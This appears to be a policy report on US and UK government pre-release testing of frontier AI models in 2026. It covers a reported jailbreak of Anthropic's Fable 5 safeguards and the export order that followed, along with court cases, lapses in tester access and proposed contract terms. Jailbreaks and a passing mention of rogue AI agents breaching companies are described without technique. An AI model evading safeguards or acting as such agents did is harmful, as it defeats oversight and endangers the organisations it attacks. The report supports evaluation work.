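Politico reported that by mid-April the center was "actively testing" the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reuters relayed the report in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) but could not immediately confirm it. Politico described the testing as quietly sidestepping Trump's ban, although the judge had blocked it almost three weeks earlier. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that Anthropic could do business with the whole government except the Pentagon while the case continued. An official told Axios that talks were progressing with the White House but not with the Defense Department.

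There is less evidence about the four weeks between Trump's directive and the injunction. Testing a model could count as "use" of Anthropic's technology, so officials could have told the center to stop testing. No report indicates that they did. In June Anthropic wrote of "nearly two years" of work with the government on pre-release testing, which makes a long break unlikely but doesn't rule out a pause of a few weeks. It is also unclear whether the center received Mythos before Anthropic's first outside partners did.

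Anthropic probably kept providing models, and there is no sign that it gave testers less than before. It publicly accused the government of retaliation and defended its two restrictions, but it doesn't appear to have threatened to stop the testing. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Defense Department move to another supplier.

#### What the courts decided

By August the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and struck down the designation. She noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive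 areas, which they would be unlikely to do with a suspected saboteur.

In September an appeals court upheld the Defense Department's other designation, made under a different law, so the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. Courts may overturn a penalty for public criticism, but in this case it took six months and part of the penalty survived, so the two rulings give companies only partial reassurance.

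### The June 2026 export control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave a small group of cyber defenders Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Both were offline three days later.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's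 Fable* (Axios, 2026).

The next day officials tried for hours to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before foreign nationals living anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was suspending both models for all customers to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

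The two sides describe the day very differently. The administration's account comes from unnamed officials and Trump's adviser David Sacks, whose post appears in the Tom's Hardware article *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

| Point | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Anthropic gave assurances that the model was safe | It told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection |
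| What the bypass unlocked | Dangerous cyber abilities that the safeguards were meant to block | A few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find |
| The demand to act | Amodei refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model | Officials gave 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat |
| Suspected Chinese access to Mythos | Part of the motive, according to a source of the news site Semafor | Officials did not raise it when they discussed the bypass |

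The main technical disagreement was over how much a single bypass matters. Sacks argued that any way around the barrier between Fable and Mythos's hacking abilities was serious. Anthropic replied that this one gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It later found that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

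#### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a license when an export might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in his letter, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

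Both uses were new. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that authority. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

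Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order before it was issued and were not required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Senior officials from several agencies had discussed the case, but a company could not have predicted the result from reading the rules.

#### Whether government testing played a part

The US government, the UK institute and private testers all helped examine the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that British testers found a jailbreak within hours that worked in single exchanges, and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed this when it released the model, and the government did not act on it.

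Amazon's finding, which anyone with access to the public model might have made, triggered the order. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had run the finding past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". The NSA was therefore involved in checking Amazon's report. No evidence suggests that the center's own tests led to the order, and the main press accounts of those two days don't mention the center.

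The Washington Post reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that the NSA was pushing for controls before Fable's launch. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked, but the expanded list had already damaged officials' trust, and losing that trust can also cause an agreement to fail.

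#### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended in deadlock. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and adopt a new way of assessing risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. This less restricted model came back before the safer one, presumably because the government knew who would use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing in his letter that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases".

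The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the center had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the center's testers thought much more highly of the original safeguards than the officials who imposed the order did. The center has not published its own assessment.

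Anthropic kept working with American testers while the order was in force and gave them the new safeguards. It also promised to give designated government partners "expanded early access" to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It would assign technical staff to help the testers, provide computing power, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

The UK institute probably lost access to both models from 12 June until at least the end of the month, because the order covered all foreign nationals and the White House had ruled out an exemption for Britain. It was testing Mythos 5 again in late July.

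Anthropic's public statements became more conciliatory as the order eased. On 12 June it called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". By 30 June it described a "constructive resolution". But it asked for formal rules in both statements, and in the first it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

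### Who could use new models in July

OpenAI had accepted a milder restriction in June, when it previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the government and agreed to limit the first release to selected partners. Mayer Brown quotes the developer, without naming it, as calling this a "short-term step" while the government worked out a repeatable process.

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was now dictating which organizations could use the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduces the report, cites two people familiar with the matter. One source expected the White House to approve partners through Gold Eagle, a new program for finding and fixing software flaws.

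A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that all testing and meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the ...".

The denial doesn't fully address the report, which was about who may use a model before it becomes widely available. A government can let a company choose its launch date and still control who gets early access. The denial is also hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement after the June order, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In June an administration official had told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration.

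Still, Lutnick was describing a model under a formal order, and CNBC's account of Gold Eagle relied on anonymous sources. Most likely, the companies had no legal duty to get approval but thought it risky to launch without it.

Both companies continued to work with the government. OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6 before its launch, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government over which partners could use Mythos 5.1 when it released the model in September. The known change was in who received the models first. Neither company is known to have reduced American testers' access.

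### Evidence of lost trust

Anthropic's lawsuit and its objections to the June order are direct evidence that it distrusted parts of the government, but not that it distrusted the testers. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain, apparently at Washington's request, and this is the only model known to have been withheld from a government tester in this period. In that case Anthropic seems to have been cooperating with the American government rather than protecting itself from it.

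A company could also react in ways outsiders wouldn't notice, such as sending the model a few days later or no longer volunteering weaknesses its own staff had found. In 2025 Anthropic gave testers internal documents on known weaknesses in its filters, and a company that feared penalties would probably cut this kind of help first. Nothing public shows that this happened in 2026, and the June promises are evidence against it.

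Those promises are weak evidence of trust, however, because Anthropic made them to a government that had just taken its best products off the market. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an "uneasy truce". A company in that position might offer more access even if it did not trust the government.

OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which is better evidence because no one is known to have forced the company to ask. But OpenAI was already calling for a stronger center in early June, before the action against Fable 5, so the request doesn't show how the company felt afterward. OpenAI may also prefer dealing with one capable center rather than several agencies.

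### Whether penalties discourage sharing

If officials restrict models because of what testers find, companies have a reason to show testers less. The government would then know less about the most dangerous models.

The June order isn't a direct test of this argument, because the finding came from Amazon. It may even have given companies a reason to share models with government testers. Keeping Fable 5 from them would not have prevented the order, since outsiders found the bypass within two days of the launch. If government testers had found it first, Anthropic could have fixed it before the public had access.

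The argument is stronger for things that only testers are likely to discover. A model with its safeguards removed may reveal a dangerous ability that ordinary customers would never see, and a company that doesn't supply that version may never have to address it. The June order gives companies some reason to worry about what testers might find, because it showed that officials could turn a disputed finding into a worldwide restriction within about a day. The government had not objected before the launch, but that did not protect Anthropic.

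The usual argument is that companies have too much to lose by walking away. In May, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that sources at leading AI companies said they were cooperating with the White House's plans, and that the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". After the June order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House.

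Sales to the government may explain less of Anthropic's continued participation in testing than they seem to. Bove wrote that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts, but the Congressional Research Service lists only a Defense Department award of up to $200 million and a State Department contract worth $18,960. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, and the Defense award, spread over its two years, would be about 0.2% of that. These figures exclude agencies' purchases of Claude through other companies, but direct sales alone would hardly keep Anthropic in a testing program it distrusted.

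The government's power over other customers' purchases is more important. Hegseth's February directive threatened Anthropic's business with every military contractor, and the June order cut off customers worldwide. Anthropic had also filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, and investors would have worried about a company whose main products could suddenly become unavailable.

Fear explains why companies kept sharing their models, but it gives them little reason to be candid. A company can keep its promises by delivering a model on time and answering the questions it is asked. Testers also need to hear about problems they didn't think to ask about, and a company will volunteer those only if it believes that admitting a weakness won't be used against it.

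A fairer process, such as the one CNAS proposes, might help. The center and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and judge how serious it is before the government responds. Comparing models would have addressed Anthropic's main complaint in June. But the center's findings would also become part of the case for restricting a model, which might make companies more guarded with the testers they have so far trusted most.

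## Why some arrangements lasted longer than others

Fear of the government may explain why Anthropic kept sharing models with American testers in 2026. It explains less about 2025, before the new administration had penalized an AI company, or about Britain, which can't block a release. At least seven other explanations are plausible, and each leads to a different expectation:

- Loose terms: a new government can rewrite a vague agreement without breaking it, so vague agreements should outlast detailed ones.
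- A national security purpose: testing should last where both main parties accept its aim.
- Benefit to companies: developers get free expert testing and good standing with officials, so they should keep sharing with the testers who help them most.
- Staff who stay: an arrangement should survive the loss of its director if the technical staff remain.
- Money and size: the better-funded body should keep its access longer.
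- Alarm at new abilities: demand for testing should rise after a frightening model appears, and testing should be vulnerable before that.
- A second government doing similar work: access should be safer when companies deal with two governments at once.

Four cases provide a rough test. The practice continued in two and stopped in two. The US memoranda lasted through 2025, when the center's testing included GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). British access lasted through the election of July 2024. The US center largely stopped publishing in 2026, and British testing did not include Mythos 5.1 that September.

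In the table, an explanation fits if the practice continued where the helpful condition was present or stopped where it was missing, and fails otherwise.

| Explanation | US memoranda, 2025 (lasted) | US publishing, 2026 (largely stopped) | British access, 2024 (lasted) | British access, September 2026 (interrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose terms | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fails |
| National security purpose | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fails |
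| Benefit to companies | Fits | Can't be tested | Fits | Fails |
| Staff who stay | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fails |
| Money and size | Fails | Fits, weakly | Probably fits | Fails |
| Alarm at new abilities | Fails | Fails | Can't be tested | Fails |
| A second government | Fits | Fails | Can't be tested | Fails |

### Loose terms and a shared purpose

Vague wording probably helped the American memoranda last. Biden's officials had presented the testing as safety research and Trump's officials wanted security work, but the two companies could agree to the change without anyone breaking a promise.

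But detailed instructions could survive too. Biden's national security memorandum listed specific risks, set a deadline and asked for tests of bias, which the new administration had little interest in, yet it stayed in force until June 2026. The British arrangement with Anthropic was extremely loose, and the institute still did not get Mythos 5.1. Loose terms explain why nobody had to cancel an agreement, but they don't explain why companies kept sending models.

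The security purpose better explains what happened in the United States. In *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) described the renewed push for testing as less about ethics and existential danger than about immediate security risks. This focus on security gave officials who had attacked Biden's AI policy a reason to keep the testing.

The focus on national security also discouraged publication and the use of foreign testers. The White House cited security as its reason for withholding models from Britain, and security was probably part of the reason for stopping the center's reports. The aim both American parties could accept was U.S. security, which a British institute can serve only indirectly.

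### What companies gain

Companies do not seem to have shared models mainly to have experts find their faults. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center, according to Transformer. Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British testers and gave it to American ones.

The value of the testing also does not explain why so few companies took part in Britain in 2024. Meta, Microsoft and xAI could presumably have received the same free help, but none is known to have given the institute a model before release that year.

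The value of good standing with officials is a better explanation. An American company needs the US government's goodwill much more than the British government's, so it has reason to put an American request ahead of a British test. OpenAI's behavior complicates this explanation a little, because the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. The institute had the same staff and money in both cases, so the difference must lie with the companies, the models or the American request.

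### Staff and money

The staff explanation accounts well for testing that continued without a permanent director. NIST's dismissals in March 2025 included no technical staff, and the center kept receiving models. It also kept receiving them in 2026, after the White House removed Collin Burns. Two sources told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined during Biden's presidency, was still its head of AI safety.

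Experienced staff can keep a testing program running as long as the decision to run it isn't in dispute. But they couldn't keep their reports public. In Britain, the institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, even though several senior staff had stayed through two changes of prime minister.

Staff who leave may be hard to replace. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, including the one that manages the center's agreements with AI companies, and none was hiring. The page gives no reason. A pause in hiring isn't a staff cut, but it could leave the work of anyone who resigns undone for some time.

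Funding is the weakest of the seven explanations. Stan reported that Bloomberg calls the UK institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, yet the institute lost access to a model because of a decision made in Washington. The US center has much less money but kept its access in 2025 and apparently in 2026.

Published figures for the American budget differ because some include a loan. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It puts British funding at almost six times that. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News left out the loan, so it shows a larger gap.

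Congressional funding has also hardly changed. A 2024 appropriations bill included up to $10 million for the institute, and Congress approved up to $10 million again in January 2026, according to Goldman. A small budget may make the center easier to pressure, which is why the table lists money as a weak fit for publishing. But the center published detailed reports on American models in 2024 with about as much money as it had when the reports stopped.

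### Alarm and a second government

American testing expanded in 2026 because of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos. The day after the center announced its three new agreements, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said future models should be released only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Goldman reported.

The 2024 memoranda survived the change of president more than a year before Mythos appeared, so alarm over Mythos can't explain why they lasted. Alarm can also work against outside testers, because once the White House saw new models as potential weapons, it had a reason to restrict who could examine them.

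*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government finished its cyber testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. But Trump had set the deadline for the framework in early June, so the breaches probably added urgency to work already under way.

Britain's involvement may have helped the agreements last in 2025, since American and British testers shared findings and companies could work with both. But cooperation between governments was weakening. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined three published joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The United States helped run the first, in November 2024, but took no part in the third, in July 2025. Companies still kept giving models to the center that summer.

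Britain's institute had tested at least two models before the United States had an agreement with any company, so it didn't need an American partner to get access. It is impossible to tell whether having one helped it keep that access after the British election of 2024, because the American memoranda came less than two months later. By September 2026, the American government was the cause of the interruption.

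### What the seven explanations miss

None of the seven explains the British interruption, because nearly everything that was supposed to protect access was in place at the time. In both lapses, the White House wanted the practice to stop. In 2025 Trump's officials reviewed Biden's AI policies, but nobody is known to have objected to the testing itself. In 2024 the incoming Labour government wanted the testing to continue.

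*Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that the institutes' influence depends on political backing and industry cooperation. Britain's institute needs backing from both the British and American governments, because an American objection can end a company's cooperation.

This account fits all four cases, but it is close to the truism that arrangements last until somebody powerful stops them. It is still useful as a reason to watch for new White House objections more closely than for elections or budget cuts. It can also be wrong, because a company's own priorities can be enough to prevent testing before release. The UK institute reportedly did not receive Gemini 2.5 Pro before its first public release in March 2025, and no government is known to have asked Google to withhold it.

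The national security purpose probably worked in the same way in 2025, by giving new officials little reason to object.

Four cases are too few to distinguish between seven explanations, especially since several helpful conditions were present together in 2025. The two lapses also came from the same White House about three months apart, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The table includes only cases that journalists noticed, so it leaves out companies that quietly declined to begin sharing models or shared them a little later each time.

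The texts of the American memoranda are secret, so outsiders can't check how loose they are or whether they restrict publication. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outside testers needed its approval to publish pre-release results, because a nondisclosure agreement covered that period. If the same rule applies to the US center, the White House may not have been the only obstacle to publishing its reports.

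### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Research on other voluntary commitments covers more cases, although most of it is about promises to the public or to several governments at once. The most relevant study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examines eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024. It turns these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence in what the companies had disclosed publicly by the end of 2024.

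Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, both through their memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies had joined the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that they used it to share non-public information with the government. A specific agreement with a testing body seems to have led companies to share more than a general promise did, though the two that signed may also have been the most willing to share.

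The scores give some support to the idea that companies keep the promises that suit them. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, although companies have good reason to keep their security measures private. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average can't have been higher than 20.8%.)

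Wang and colleagues point out that revoking Biden's executive order didn't undo these commitments either. But their evidence ends three weeks before Trump took office, so it can't show whether companies kept their promises as well afterward.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing how they would identify and manage catastrophic risks. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

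*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 existing frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised considerably more, even if nuclear power standards are perhaps a lot to ask of a young industry.

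The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgment. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026, and decided themselves how to weight each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did.

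Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened those pledges while continuing to work with government testers. Both commitments were voluntary, so their legal form can't explain the difference. The companies probably had more to lose by keeping the pledges. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, while one that shares a model with testers loses some staff time and takes a small risk of exposing its secrets. If so, the testing agreements may have lasted partly because they required so little, and agreements that could delay a launch might not last as long.

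### Whether loose terms hid changes in substance

Newspapers soon reported the large changes of 2026, the British exclusion and the order to stop publishing. Smaller changes are harder to find, and the agreements don't appear to require anyone to announce them. The public didn't learn that officials were renegotiating the 2024 memoranda until the work was finished.

In its surveys, the Future of Life Institute asks companies for the longest continuous access any outside tester had before a release, which allows a rare comparison over time.

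| Company | Model in the 2025 survey | Longest access | Model in the 2026 survey | Longest access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | GPT-5.5 | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 |

Google DeepMind reported a shorter testing time than before, while OpenAI's answer did not change. The figures cover all outside testers, and those named for Gemini 3.1 Pro are private firms, so the figures don't show that any government had less time to test. The newer model may also have needed less testing. But a government's testing window could shrink in the same way without breaching a loosely worded agreement, and outsiders probably wouldn't learn of it unless someone asked.

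The list of testers can change just as quietly. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index names both US and British government testers for GPT-5.5, but only British ones for Claude Opus 4.7. The US center may still have tested Opus 4.7. If it didn't, the known terms of its agreement aren't enough to determine whether that was a breach.

Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in the companies' safety frameworks. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Some commitments became weaker in later versions, and without a record of what changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Researchers could compare versions of the frameworks because they are public, but they can't do the same with the American memoranda.

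Flexible terms also protect companies less than they may seem to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated AI companies' voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six criteria and strained on the other two. It argued in April that no institution could compel a leading AI company to withdraw a model. Two months later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market. A voluntary agreement leaves the government's other powers intact, so a company that keeps its terms vague can still be compelled, and it may have fewer written assurances to cite when officials act.

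The 2024 memoranda probably had to be somewhat loose to survive the change of president. If they had required tests for bias, or described their purpose only in the language of Biden's order, Trump's officials would have had a reason to end them. But a minimum number of days for testing, or a requirement to tell the public when the terms changed, could probably have survived. No official is known to have objected to either in 2025. The companies, however, might have refused to agree to them.

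## Terms and laws that could carry access through the next transition

More specific wording can make a lapse in a voluntary agreement visible, though it can't force a company to keep sharing models. If a company promised 20 working days of access instead of access "prior to" release, both sides would know when it had given less, and so would the public if the agreement were published.

Two bills in Congress contain wording that could be reused whether or not they pass. The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the US center a statutory basis. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to open their systems to private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department.

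### Who is bound, and to which models

The government party to an agreement should be an office that will outlast the testing body, such as the commerce secretary, and the agreement should also cover any body that takes over the work. It would then still apply if the testing body is renamed, its department is abolished or its staff are transferred. Such terms are easy to include, but a company may not want its secrets to pass automatically to a regulator or an intelligence agency. The agreement could give the company 30 days to object if the successor has powers that the old body lacked.

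The main text of the June version of the AI Security and Innovation Act sets up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", but its entry for the table of contents uses the center's 2025 name, and neither is the center's current name. The bill also has no provision transferring existing agreements to the new center.

If an agreement promises access to "major" models, the company can decide for itself which models count. The FRONTIER Act instead covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. That threshold is easy to check from the company's records, but it misses smaller models that are very good at hacking. Under the other bill, the center's director would publish a list of the abilities that bring a model into scope. This follows the danger more closely, but determining whether a model is covered may itself require testing.

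A practical compromise is a clause that requires the company to tell the testers about every planned release, including updates and new tools, and lets the testers choose which to test. Companies may refuse because the list would reveal their product plans.

"Release" needs a definition because some launches are experimental or open only to selected customers. The FRONTIER Act has a good one, under which a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Both kinds of launch would count, but giving testers access would not. A company could still describe a preview for paying customers as an evaluation, so a drafter might add that nobody who pays for access counts as a tester. Testing would have to start earlier under this definition, and a company that wants network defenders to have a new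 model quickly may object to that.

### How long and how deep

A minimum testing period prevents the gradual shortening that loose wording allows. The days should count only while testers have a version close to the final one, or the company could begin the period with an early version that barely works. The minimum may delay release, but by less if testing runs alongside the company's own checks. A company facing close competition will probably want an exception for urgent releases, which testers can accept if the company has to give its reason in writing.

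The window would matter less if testers worked inside the company all year. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic that month to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. But outside evaluators don't have to come from a government.

Even a long testing window is of limited use if testers get only the public version of the model. The agreement should give them a version with reduced safeguards and, if the model reasons in writing before it answers, access to that reasoning. This term probably poses the greatest security risk of any, because a leak or an accident would involve the most dangerous version. Keeping the model on the company's own computers and requiring both sides to approve any internet connection would reduce that risk. Companies may also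 worry about what the tests will find.

A clause covering several of these points might read as follows:

> These terms are only an illustration. The company will give the testing body, or any government body that takes over its work, access to each covered model for at least 20 working days before anyone else outside the company can use it. Access includes a version of the model with its refusals and filters removed. If the company can't give the full 20 days, it will explain why in writing. Once the model is on sale, either side may publish the number of days given. Either side may end this agreement with 90 days' written notice, and access continues during that time.

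Twenty working days is about four weeks, close to the 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409, so both sets of testers could use the same period if they worked in parallel.

A three-month notice period would guard against sudden exits, including by new officials who haven't yet learned what the testing is for. If a new administration took office on 20 January 2029 and gave notice that day, access would continue until 20 April. The company has a reason to refuse this term, because it would have to keep sharing models during those months with a government it might distrust. New officials may also dislike having to continue a program they want to end.

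### Secrets, findings and publication

A data clause would address the loss of trust by stating who may see the company's material, where they keep it, when they delete it and which other agencies may receive it. It should also bar the company from logging the testers' questions. The AI Security and Innovation Act would exempt anything that companies share with the center from freedom of information requests. That protection is strong, but it would remove one of the few ways outsiders can check on the testing. Officials may refuse a short list of recipients because they might need to warn an agency that isn't on it.

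The two bills set nearly opposite rules for what the government may do with a bad result. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information a company shared to regulate the company's related activities. Companies should be more candid because they would have less reason to fear penalties, but officials might be unable to act on a danger their own testers had found. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

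As a compromise, an agreement could bar the government from using findings in purchasing decisions or to fine a company for a fault it fixes promptly, except in emergencies. A government could hardly accept a complete ban on using what it learns, but a company that has been through something like the June 2026 export order may not accept much less.

The FRONTIER Act is the better model for rules on publication. A developer would have 30 days to publish each verifier's report. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to describe and justify what it removed. The Commerce Department would review any redaction an official thought too broad. The other bill lets the center's director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", which would not have prevented the 2026 halt in publishing.

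A testing agreement could set separate disclosure rules for findings and for basic facts about the testing. It could let either side publish the model's name, the dates of access and the areas tested once the model is on sale. The public could then learn from the company whether testers still had access, even if an order silenced the testers. Companies may resist because the public would see when testers had little time, and officials may resist because they would lose control of the announcement.

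### If another government objects

An agreement between Britain and an American company cannot override American law, but it can treat legal orders differently from requests. The company could promise to depart from the schedule only when a law or a written order requires it to. It would tell the British testers about any request within two working days, and otherwise let both governments test in parallel. These terms are aimed at interruptions like the one in September 2026. They would put the company between two governments, though, and a company that needs Washington's goodwill may well refuse them.

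An agreement between the two governments is a more promising place for such a term. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those of foreign adversaries. But it would not stop the White House from asking companies to withhold a model from those institutes.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. British testers probably couldn't rely on this to protect their access, because the bill doesn't treat lending them a model as deployment and officials could restrict a model on other grounds.

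### Bills in Congress

The bill that would establish the government's testers in law would not require anyone to give them a model to test. The main bill that would require companies to grant access would give that access to private verifiers.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, passed the House Science Committee unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It provides for voluntary agreements covering classified and unclassified tests. It would also include the center's director in any White House process on AI policy, which would have helped when officials kept the center out of meetings. The law would expire after five years, so if Congress enacted it in 2027, it would cover the change of president in January 2029 but not the next one, in 2033.

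The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records and systems and question staff, and would report at least every six months. The reports wouldn't have to coincide with releases, so a company could launch a model between two of them. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after a significant change to a model.

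The sponsors had published a broader draft in June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would formally establish the center and have large developers report serious safety incidents to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, those reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce instead.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, also relies on private evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported.

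Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls this draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but considers its provisions on companies' security better. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the department would need a court order to stop a model. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording that overrides state laws.

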